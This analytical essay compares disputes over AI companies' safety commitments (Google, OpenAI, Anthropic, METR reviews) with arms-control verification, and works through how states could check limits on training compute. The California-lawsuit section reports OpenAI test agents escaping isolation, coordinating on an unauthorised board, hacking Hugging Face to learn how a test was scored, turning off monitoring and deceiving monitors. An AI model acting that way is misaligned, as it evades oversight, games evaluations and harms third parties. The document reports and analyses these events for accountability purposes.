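The same two problems came up again in the negotiations for the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which the two countries signed in July 1991. The American negotiator Edward Rowny recalled in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs* that, late in the talks, the Soviets were still refusing to exchange telemetry that the United States considered critical. They also refused to let throw-weight count in the definition of a new missile.

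START solved the telemetry problem by requiring each side to broadcast its missile test data without encryption, with a few exceptions, and then give the other side recordings and the information needed to interpret them. The United States no longer had to say which channels it needed. A separate protocol set out how to calculate throw-weight from flight tests, including what to assume about the Earth's shape and the fuel left in each stage. It also required the two sides to tell each other the resulting values, limited growth in an existing missile's throw-weight to 21%, and included a procedure for settling disagreements. The two governments kept adjusting these rules after signing. A Defense Department list of later agreements includes changes to the telemetry protocol and procedures for weighing missiles.

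## Disputes over whether AI companies kept their safety commitments

Most safety promises from AI companies began as public commitments with no legal force, similar to SALT II after 1981. Outsiders have since accused several companies of breaking them. Four disputes from 2025 and 2026 involve Google, Anthropic and, twice, OpenAI. The accusers and the companies often agreed about what had happened but disagreed about what the promise required. Where the facts were in doubt, the company usually held the evidence.

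### Pledges, frameworks and laws

In May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They promised to assess the risks of their most capable, or "frontier", models before deploying them, and to set thresholds above which severe risks would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They committed to "public transparency" about how they did this, unless publication would increase the risks or reveal more commercial secrets than the benefit justified. The commitments include no deadline for publishing a model's test results and no appointed judge of compliance.

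Four leading developers had made an earlier pledge, at a 2023 summit, to open their systems to testing before release. Politico reported in April 2024 that three of them had not yet given the British government's AI Safety Institute this access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

The Seoul signatories also agreed to publish safety frameworks, which specify which model capabilities trigger which safeguards, by the next AI summit, held in France in February 2025. Each company writes its own framework, tests its models against it, and judges and announces the result. It can also change the rules. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on a report by the AI company Anthropic, Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had replaced simple definitions of its risk thresholds with more detailed ones. Detailed definitions can be easier to check,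 but they make it harder to compare one report with the last.

California gave these frameworks legal force through Senate Bill 53, which its governor signed in September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). Under *SB 53*, a large developer must "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework and then follow it. It must not make misleading statements about its compliance, though the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A company may choose its own thresholds and may amend the framework if it publishes the change and its reasons, so it controls the wording of the commitments it must keep. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has summarised related rules in New York, Illinois and the European Union.

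### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the "experimental" label

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, labelled it "experimental" and within days offered it to all its free users. The model card, a document describing a model and its safety tests, came out 22 days after the release and contained little about safety. Google added detailed results, including tests of the model's hacking ability, on 28 April. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI UK, accusing Google of failing to honour the Seoul commitments. Time magazine reported the letter and Google's reply.

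Nobody disputed the dates. The parliamentarians argued that Google's obligations applied to any model that anyone could use, even one the company called experimental. In April, a Google product director had told the news site TechCrunch that the company used experimental releases to collect feedback and would publish a model card at the full launch. Google told Time that it was fulfilling the Seoul commitments and that the model had gone through rigorous safety checks.

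Google has a defence on a narrow reading, because the commitments set no date for publishing a model's test results. But they require companies to assess risks before deployment, and the public cannot tell whether a company has done so if the results appear a month later. They also contain no exemption for experimental models. There would have been little to dispute if the signatories had defined "deployment" and set a deadline, as the letter asked Google to do.

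The letter also raised the factual question of whether anyone outside Google had tested the model. The Seoul companies had promised to explain how, if at all, governments and other outsiders took part in assessing risks. In April Google mentioned external testers without naming them. In August, in answer to a journalist at Time, it said that they included the British institute, by then renamed the AI Security Institute, and that the institute had received the model only after its release. Google had held this information all along. The parliamentarians' charge remains unresolved because nobody has the authority to rule on it.

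### GPT-5.3-Codex and "in conjunction with"

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity on our preparedness framework", as Fortune (2026) reported. But in the technical document published with the model, OpenAI wrote that it was "treating" the model as High as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold.

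Five days later, Fortune reported that, according to the AI watchdog group the Midas Project, OpenAI did not appear to have put required safeguards in place before the release. OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to keep them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. If the Midas Project was right, OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore also a law that was less than six weeks old.

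OpenAI replied that it was complying with SB 53 and that the group had misread the framework, though it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI read the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only for a model that combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had stated this reading in the document that accompanied the release, using the phrase "in conjunction with".

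This was mainly a dispute about wording, like the argument over whether the SS-25 was a "new type" of missile. But the Soviet and American governments had negotiated their rule together, whereas OpenAI wrote its own and published its clarification along with the model the rule was supposed to govern, when it could have amended the framework first. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, and the same approach would favour the Midas Project. The exemption for good-faith statements might protect OpenAI from a charge of misleading the public, but it would not excuse a failure to follow the framework.

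Even under OpenAI's reading, the model would have needed the safeguards if it had long-range autonomy, which is a question of fact. OpenAI ran the relevant tests. It also advertised the model as able to take on "long-running tasks that involve research, tool use, and complex execution". That gives the critics a little support, but a model that works for hours on a programming job set up by a person can still fail when it has to manage itself over weeks. Even with full access to the model, outsiders could not have settled the question, because there was no agreed measure of autonomy.

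One reason to be careful about punishing OpenAI here is that it applied the High label before it was sure the label was warranted. If a precautionary label brings the same legal duties as a proven capability, companies have a reason to wait for proof before applying it. A framework could avoid this by stating whether "treated as High" and "High" trigger the same safeguards.

The attorney general's office told Fortune that it would not comment on investigations, even to confirm or deny them. No public finding on the charge has followed.

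### Anthropic's factor of two

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a threshold for when AI dramatically accelerates AI research. Faster progress leaves less time to test each model and improve its safeguards before the next one arrives. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the threshold as defined in Anthropic's policy from July 2026. Anthropic meets it if it observes or expects progress in overall capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The acceleration must also plausibly result from AI automating the research, and not from faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

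In a risk report published in August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, which Brinsa (2026) compares with the public one in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just under two and thought it more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

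The public sentence may well have been accurate, but it left out Anthropic's own doubt about whether it had already reached the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed what it called the early warning threshold. METR objected that Anthropic had understated the acceleration, but did not accuse the company of hiding a dangerous model.

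The same day, METR published the results of a much larger inquiry, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main results.

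| Estimate of the speed-up since October 2025 | Multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from the index | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Estimate using models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

These figures do not settle whether Anthropic had observed a doubling. Modeling the main estimate as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a spread that matches the top of METR's interval, gives about a 40% chance that the true figure is above 2. The measurement is too imprecise to show whether the true figure exceeds a limit so close to the estimate, as was the case for Soviet tests with estimated yields near 150 kilotons.

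The definition of the threshold leaves more room for argument. Anthropic's baseline is the fastest sustained rate of the earlier period, while METR compared recent progress with the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025. If progress was faster than average for a sustained part of that period, the speed-up over Anthropic's baseline would be smaller. METR's overall judgement also covers only well-specified tasks, while the threshold refers to overall capabilities.

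It is also unclear how much of the doubling AI itself has to cause. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If only that part counted, the main estimate would fall to

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7

which is below the threshold. If AI merely has to be a plausible main cause, the full 1.9 counts. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, read the policy and the report together and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

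Earlier that week, Anthropic had written in the securities filing for its planned stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, and that this judgement did not depend on what it had observed from current models.

The policy covers expected as well as observed progress, so this was a legitimate way to meet the threshold. It also allowed Anthropic to accept METR's practical conclusion without conceding that its August statement had been wrong. Nobody outside the company can check the forecast behind the later statement. A company has legal reasons to be accurate in a securities filing, but admitting rapid progress there is not especially damaging, because investors may see it as good news.

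By December 2026 the two sides agreed that the threshold applied, but they had not agreed on whether Anthropic had already crossed it that summer, when the company said publicly that the factor was not yet two.

### METR's access to Anthropic

By then, METR had been reviewing Anthropic's claims for about a year, starting with its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for which Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts. METR's later reviews show how much an outsider can learn with different degrees of access.

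In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of how its staff used the models. METR criticised the small sample and the framing of the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence that had appeared since, including its own tests of the model. METR thus judged whether Anthropic's claim was right separately from whether Anthropic had shown it to be right. American officials had not made this distinction when they called Soviet tests "likely" violations because they could not verify compliance.

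The October review of misalignment risk, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, was smaller. Anthropic had raised its own estimate of this risk from "very low" to "low" (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report. Their best guess was that Anthropic's estimate was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They had less confidence in its safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

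Some of the examples Anthropic withheld from the public report led the METR reviewers to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither. After Anthropic commented on the review, the reviewers changed little beyond minor points of wording and method.

For the November assessment, METR staff worked with Anthropic's records for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. They saw internal training metrics and benchmark scores for models that Anthropic had not released. These scores mattered a great deal because, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone who looked only at public models could still argue that the pace of progress had hardly changed apart from one jump. By his account, adding recent internal models raised the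 estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. He also notes that METR's team had not expected a large acceleration. That makes the finding somewhat more credible, since the team had no earlier prediction to defend.

METR did not get to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, because evidence about why research has sped up may help a competitor do the same, but it is also convenient for Anthropic. The public cannot tell how much of the redacted material was dangerous to release. The United States faced a similar conflict when it kept its seismic constants secret.

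The terms did limit Anthropic's control. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It published its highest-level conclusions about risk uncut, along with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know where the gaps are, but they still have to trust METR's judgement about the redacted evidence, much of which METR says had several plausible interpretations.

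METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it accepted free use of the company's models for the work, and it needs the goodwill of AI companies to get similar access again. Its critical reviews of two Anthropic risk reports in 2026 suggest that this dependence has not stopped it from criticizing the company. Even so, a second team with the same access would be a better check on METR's findings than METR's reputation is.

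### California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills escaped a supposedly isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Agents are AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks with little human direction. According to KQED, Hugging Face reported an automated intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

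Within days, critics argued that the models had reached "Critical", the highest level in OpenAI's framework. The 2025 edition counted a model as Critical if, among other tests, it could plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from only a high-level goal. The framework requires safeguards at that level before development can continue. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI and the founder of the Midas Project both told Fortune that the models seemed to qualify. Whether they were right depends partly on what the agents did and partly on whether Hugging Face was a "hardened" target, a word open to a similar dispute to the one over "in conjunction with". The break-in shows that some OpenAI models could act independently for days, but these models were later and more capable than GPT-5.3-Codex, so it does not settle the February dispute.

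California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November, after an investigation and a subpoena. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), he alleges violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and asks the court to end a public nuisance. For these claims, he has to persuade the court that OpenAI's practices were unlawful or endangered the public, or that its statements about safety misled people, but he does not have to show that OpenAI crossed a threshold in its framework.

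OpenAI had also made a binding promise to Bonta. The agreement he signed when he cleared the company's restructuring in 2025 required an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) mentioned this agreement when the investigation began. It is easy to check that the committee exists, but that does not prove its reviews are any good.

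In the complaint, Bonta alleges that OpenAI has trained and evaluated models that "fail to follow instructions, cheat on tasks" and deceive the systems that monitor them (quoted in Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs and monitored its experiments poorly. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, responded that the suit appeared to single out the company for a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since July.

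Outside evidence supports the claim that other companies share the problem. METR lists two exercises in which its staff spent three weeks trying to defeat a company's internal monitoring of AI agents, at Anthropic in March 2026 and at OpenAI in October. Both times they found new vulnerabilities. These findings weaken the suggestion that OpenAI was unusually careless, but they do not answer the charge that it misled the public, because a company can be dishonest about a weakness that others share.

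The main facts of the break-in are undisputed. OpenAI acknowledged in an August report that its experimental models had bypassed the controls meant to isolate them and compromised Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI said the incident did not affect customer data, but Hugging Face said the intruders had accessed five customer datasets. The two statements are compatible if OpenAI meant only its own customers, but a reader could easily have thought it meant Hugging Face's customers too.

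The agents' motive was less clear from outside OpenAI. Hugging Face concluded from the traces on its own servers that the intruders were after the answers to a cybersecurity test. OpenAI held the records of the agents' reasoning and communications. METR examined the agents' behaviour and reasoning in a brief independent investigation published in August. It found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be to learn how the test was scored, not to steal the answers. Hugging Face's inference was reasonable given its evidence, but access to the agents' reasoning corrected it. The figure of 700 also appears in California's complaint, but it probably comes from the same records, so it does not independently confirm METR's count.

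The subpoena appears to have revealed incidents that OpenAI had not disclosed voluntarily. According to Xinhua's summary of the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 test incidents, but it had made only 27 public. If both numbers count the same kind of event, the public had heard about roughly a third of them. But the numbers may not be comparable, because OpenAI might have published the serious cases and left out brief or harmless ones, and "lost control" can cover anything from a minor breach of instructions to an attack on another company. The court will need the list of incidents and the definition used to compile it to judge whether the omission was deceptive.

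The financial penalties also depend on how the court counts. The law allows $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, and the state has sued two OpenAI entities. If each of the 53 or more undisclosed incidents were one violation by both, the total would start at

53 × 2 × $2,500 = $265,000

which is a trivial sum for OpenAI. California courts have sometimes counted one violation for every person a company misled. With a million people, that would come to $2.5 billion for each defendant. Bonta is also asking the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and to make it give up any profits from the alleged violations.

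SB 53 seems to have been of little use in the incident. It requires companies to report loss of control over a model if someone dies or suffers bodily injury, which nobody alleges here. In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, after lobbying against it the year before. One expert told Fortune that stricter rules might also help the company by holding back its competitors.

Bonta's case relies partly on OpenAI's own publications. He cites its October disclosure that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn off monitoring, and its later research report finding that more capable models were harder to supervise. Using such admissions is normal in litigation, but other companies may conclude that they should publish less. However, the alleged gap between 80 incidents and 27 suggests that withholding cases can also be grounds for a suit.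 The case was still pending in early December 2026, and the court had not ruled on whether OpenAI had misled anyone.

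## How a dispute between states over AI training limits would arise

No court can order the American or Chinese government to hand over its records, as a California court can order OpenAI to do. By early December 2026, the two governments had not agreed on any limit on AI training that either could accuse the other of exceeding. But American officials already accuse Chinese companies of using smuggled chips and copying American models. Researchers have also worked out in some detail how states might check compliance with a limit. Their proposals and published figures from real training runs suggest which facts the two governments would dispute.

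### Guardrails without written limits

The main US-China agreement on AI came out of President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026. The two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with a meeting in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Both confirmed the channel, but the summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

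The United States and China announced their channel for AI incidents in different terms. According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the White House said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name. The Chinese announcement, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), called it "artificial intelligence". Berkowitz also noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. The Standing Consultative Commission of 1972 also had a vague mandate, but its members could at least compare an odd observation with the text of a treaty.

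Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told reporters that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). In the Chinese account (Xiong, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*), Xi urged guarding against AI's security risks and keeping it under human control, and Trump called for more cooperation on "super intelligence", but there is no mention of an agreement on guardrails. Neither leader is on record as proposing a limit on training or a way to check one.

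The United States and China also disagree about who should write any rules. Trump rejected global AI regulation on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI but is also willing to talk to Washington, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

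Reports already give two versions of one understanding between the United States and China on military AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Thorbecke quotes him as saying that AI should "not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". A drone that chose a minor target by itself would break the first version but perhaps not the second. The Chinese account of the meeting mentions neither. If the United States later accused China of breaking this understanding, China could reply that it had never accepted the American wording, as the Soviet Union did over the SS-19 missile.

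### Smuggled chips and copied models

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China. In June 2025 a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had access to large volumes of Nvidia's H100 chips despite the ban, and had tried to use shell companies in South-East Asia to get round it. Nvidia, the American manufacturer, replied that its own review indicated that DeepSeek had used lawfully bought H800 chips, a version made for the Chinese market.

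Estimates of how many AI chips are smuggled into China are very rough. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security in 2025, estimated that the number in 2024 was between 10,000 and several hundred thousand. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the two presidents did not resolve their dispute over chip controls in Shenzhen. Analysts interviewed for CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected new American chip curbs to strain the truce.

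The second charge concerns distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of doing this since at least late 2024. They alleged that the companies had extracted billions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, in millions of exchanges with American models, using proxies and shared subscriptions to evade restrictions on access. The agencies thought the Chinese government was "likely" aware of it.

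China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless and without legal basis, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It said that distillation was common practice and that some American companies had distilled Chinese models, and it threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms. It also accused the United States of seeking a monopoly on computing power. It did not address the alleged proxies. The same day, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning objected to "unfounded accusations" but said she had not read the reports, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China, says FM* (2026).

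Much of this dispute is about what the rules are. The American agencies accept that distillation can be legitimate, but object to its scale and to how the Chinese companies gained access. The terms of use they cite are contracts between companies and their customers, and the two governments have no agreement on the subject. This gives the ministry a legal argument, but does not settle whether the Chinese companies did what the agencies allege. American and Chinese companies each hold their own records of the alleged distillation, and neither government can inspect both sets.

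The two charges would matter more under a treaty, because a state could have smuggled chips that it never declared, and a distilled model benefits from computing that somebody else did.

### How states could check a training limit

Researchers most often propose a limit on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, and training them requires large numbers of chips that only a few companies can make. Legislators already use compute thresholds to decide which models need stricter rules. The threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP in the European Union and 10²⁶ FLOP in California's Senate Bill 53.

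*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) uses a limit on the size of training runs as one of its main examples, partly because size can be a proxy for risk. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cautions that proving a run stayed below a limit does not prove that the limit was the right one.

A state that agreed to a limit would declare its large training runs. The other side would then have to check that these declarations were accurate and that there were no undeclared runs. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to do this for activities that use thousands of chips for several months. Three use technical devices and three depend on people. Scher and Thiergart describe many of the same methods and add physical inspections.

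| Check | What it could show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips and install cameras | How much computing a declared site can do | Misses chips the state did not declare |
| Power meters and other external sensors | How hard a site is working | Training can look like other work |
| Register of jobs, with partial re-runs | Whether declared jobs account for the chips' time | Needs computers that both sides trust |
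| Devices on the cables between chips | Whether the data traffic fits the declared job | Technical and security problems remain |
| Security features inside the chips | What the chips are computing | Existing chips may be too insecure |
| Whistleblowers and staff interviews | Any violation, including hidden sites | Depends on who knows and who will talk |
| National intelligence | Any violation, including hidden sites | Other countries can hardly check it |

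The register of jobs is central to what both groups call compute accounting. A data centre records what each of its chips does. Inspectors pick some of the recorded jobs, repeat parts of them on a secure computer and compare the results. If the results match, the inspectors subtract the time those jobs needed from the total time the chips were available. The state passes if the remaining chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. Scher and Thiergart call the need for mutually trusted computers "a tall order", because the inspected state would hand over its most valuable code and data.

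They would rather follow chips from the factory than search for secret data centres. Only a few companies make advanced chips, whereas a hidden data centre may be hard to find, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several sites. They also suggest limiting the connections between chips. In their example, chips in groups of 128 have fast links to each other but very slow links to the outside. Such a group could answer users' questions efficiently but could not take part efficiently in a large training run.

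Some of these checks could be used much sooner than others. Inspectors could start counting chips at once if governments let them in, and whistleblower programmes need little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that a state could get round the technical devices until they have had much more research and testing.

A US-China agreement would probably rely heavily on each side's own inspectors and intelligence. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, examines 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties. It finds that bilateral treaties used the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time, and that all ten clauses protecting national technical means were in bilateral treaties. The paper also warns that AI is harder to inspect than a chemical weapon such as sarin, which has no civilian use, because the same cluster of chips can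 train both medical models and cyberweapons.

Showing that a country has no undeclared chips anywhere would require proving a negative. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) draws warnings from arms control, starting with the test-ban talks of 1963.

### DeepSeek-V3 and two routes to one number

Analysts can estimate a model's training compute from its size and training data, or from the chips used to train it. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, is a good example because DeepSeek published the figures for both methods, although the model is old and small by the standards of late 2026.

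The size of a model is its number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets. For each token, the chips perform about two operations per parameter when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when they work out how to improve the parameters. That gives a common rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so

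6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The second method starts from the hardware. DeepSeek reported 2.664 million chip-hours on H800 chips for the main training run. An H800 can theoretically perform about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second with 16-bit numbers, so at full speed the chips would have performed

2.664 × 10⁶ × 3,600 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Chips never reach their peak speed in training, because they spend time waiting for data and for one another. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that goes into the arithmetic of training. The two methods agree if DeepSeek's utilisation was about 35%.

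This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 35% is the value that makes the two results equal, not an independent measurement, and all the inputs came from the same company. Still, 35% is plausible, since Meta reported 38 to 43% for its largest Llama 3 model in 2024. If DeepSeek had secretly trained on twice as many tokens in the same chip-hours, its utilisation would have been about 70%, which is hard to believe. If it had instead used twice as many chip-hours as it reported, its utilisation would have been about 17%, which is low but possible. The comparison therefore limits how much training DeepSeek could have hidden within the reported chip-hours, but it is much worse at revealing unreported ones.

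It also could not settle how many chips the company had. DeepSeek said it had trained the model on a cluster of 2,048 chips, which would need about 54 days to run for the reported hours. In January 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that the company had access to around 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips of several types, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the American company Scale AI, also gave a figure of 50,000. These claims don't contradict DeepSeek's report, which covered one training run and explicitly excluded earlier research and experiments.

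Under a limit on each model, the size of the chip stock would not affect whether DeepSeek-V3 itself complied. But 50,000 similar chips, if available, could have carried out a training run about 24 times as large in the same 54 days. A state could therefore accept every figure in the declaration and still suspect an undeclared model.

### A hypothetical limit of 10²⁷ operations

Suppose two countries, A and B, agree that neither will train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP. From satellite images, purchase records and power use, A's analysts conclude that B has trained a model on 300,000 chips for 100 days. Each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second. At full speed the chips would perform

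300,000 × 10¹⁵ × 100 × 86,400 ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day.

| Utilisation | Training compute | Position under the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.8 × 10²⁷ | Below |
| 40% | 1.0 × 10²⁷ | Slightly above, at 1.04 |
| 50% | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | Above |

B crosses the limit at a utilisation of about 38.6%. DeepSeek's figure would put B below the limit, while Meta's range would allow B to be above or below it. Even if A knew exactly how many chips B used and how long the run lasted, it could not tell from these whether B had complied.

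The finding would then depend heavily on the utilisation A's analysts assumed. Suppose they expect 40%, with a bell curve that puts about two-thirds of the probability between 35 and 45%. They would put the chance of a violation at 61%. Colleagues who expected 35% with the same spread would put it at 24%. The two groups could agree on everything they had observed, and one could still honestly report a "likely violation" while the other reported probable compliance.

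B, meanwhile, declares a model with 1.5 trillion active parameters, trained on 100 trillion tokens:

6 × (1.5 × 10¹²) × (100 × 10¹²) = 0.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP

This is legal, and it fits the hardware if utilisation was about 35%. A's experts then repeat part of the job on a trusted computer and find that B's software can reach 45% on the same type of chip. At that rate the declared training would have taken only 77 days. B could have run about 0.27 × 10²⁷ more operations in the other 23 days. If B spent them on the same model, the total was nearly 1.2 × 10²⁷ and B broke the agreement.

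B could have an innocent explanation for the missing 23 days. Its engineers may have used some of the chips to run experiments or serve customers, and they may have lost time to breakdowns. Meta's engineers counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days when they trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 300,000 would have about 140 interruptions a day. A small trusted computer would have very few, so the 45% that A's experts measured on one may be well above what B could sustain.

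Whether A believed this would depend on the records B had kept of those 23 days. B might refuse to release them because they would reveal its research. Baker and colleagues mention that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a breach of procedure and as grounds for presuming a real violation, as nuclear inspectors can. A country that had agreed to this presumption beforehand would have little ground to object to it later. Without such an agreement, if A inferred a violation from B's refusal, it would be treating its own uncertainty as evidence against B, as American officials did with Soviet nuclear tests.

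Power readings would not help A much. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, the site uses about 420 megawatts. A could detect a load of that size, and a sudden drop might show when the training stopped. But running models for customers also uses a lot of power. Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to tell training from other work by power use alone when a well-resourced state is trying to hide the difference, although temporary access to the code would help.

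### Random and systematic errors

Some of A's errors would shrink as it collected more data, and others would not.

| Quantity | Random error | Systematic error |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Miscounts at individual sites | Undeclared chips, or a wrong figure for power per chip |
| Length of the run | Gaps in the power readings | Counting work for customers as training |
| Utilisation | Breakdowns that vary from day to day | A wrong assumption about B's software |

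Suppose A knows the number of chips to within 10%, the length of the run to within 5% and the utilisation to within 25%, meaning between 30 and 50%. If these errors are independent, the uncertainty in the total is

√(10² + 5² + 25²) ≈ 27%

If inspectors then counted every chip and timed the run perfectly, the uncertainty would fall only to 25%. Counting chips would still be essential for finding undeclared capacity, but would barely help inspectors decide whether a known run was legal.

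A wrong assumption about utilisation would skew A's estimates of all B's runs the same way. If A assumes 40% and B's engineers achieve only 30%, A overestimates each run by a third. B could keep all its runs at a legal 0.8 × 10²⁷, and A would record a series of violations at about 1.07 × 10²⁷. Every new run would seem to strengthen the case, as happened when American analysts used too small a correction for Soviet nuclear tests. If B's engineers achieve 50%, an illegal run of 1.2 × 10²⁷ would look like a legal 0.96 × 10²⁷, and A would miss every such run.

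A could reduce this error by calibration, with its inspectors timing a job of known size that B ran on the disputed chips. But the measurement would go out of date much faster than one at a nuclear test site, where the rock stays the same between explosions. Utilisation changes whenever engineers rewrite the software, rebuild the network or design a different kind of model. B's engineers could also deliberately run the test job inefficiently, which would lead A to underestimate the size of their later runs.

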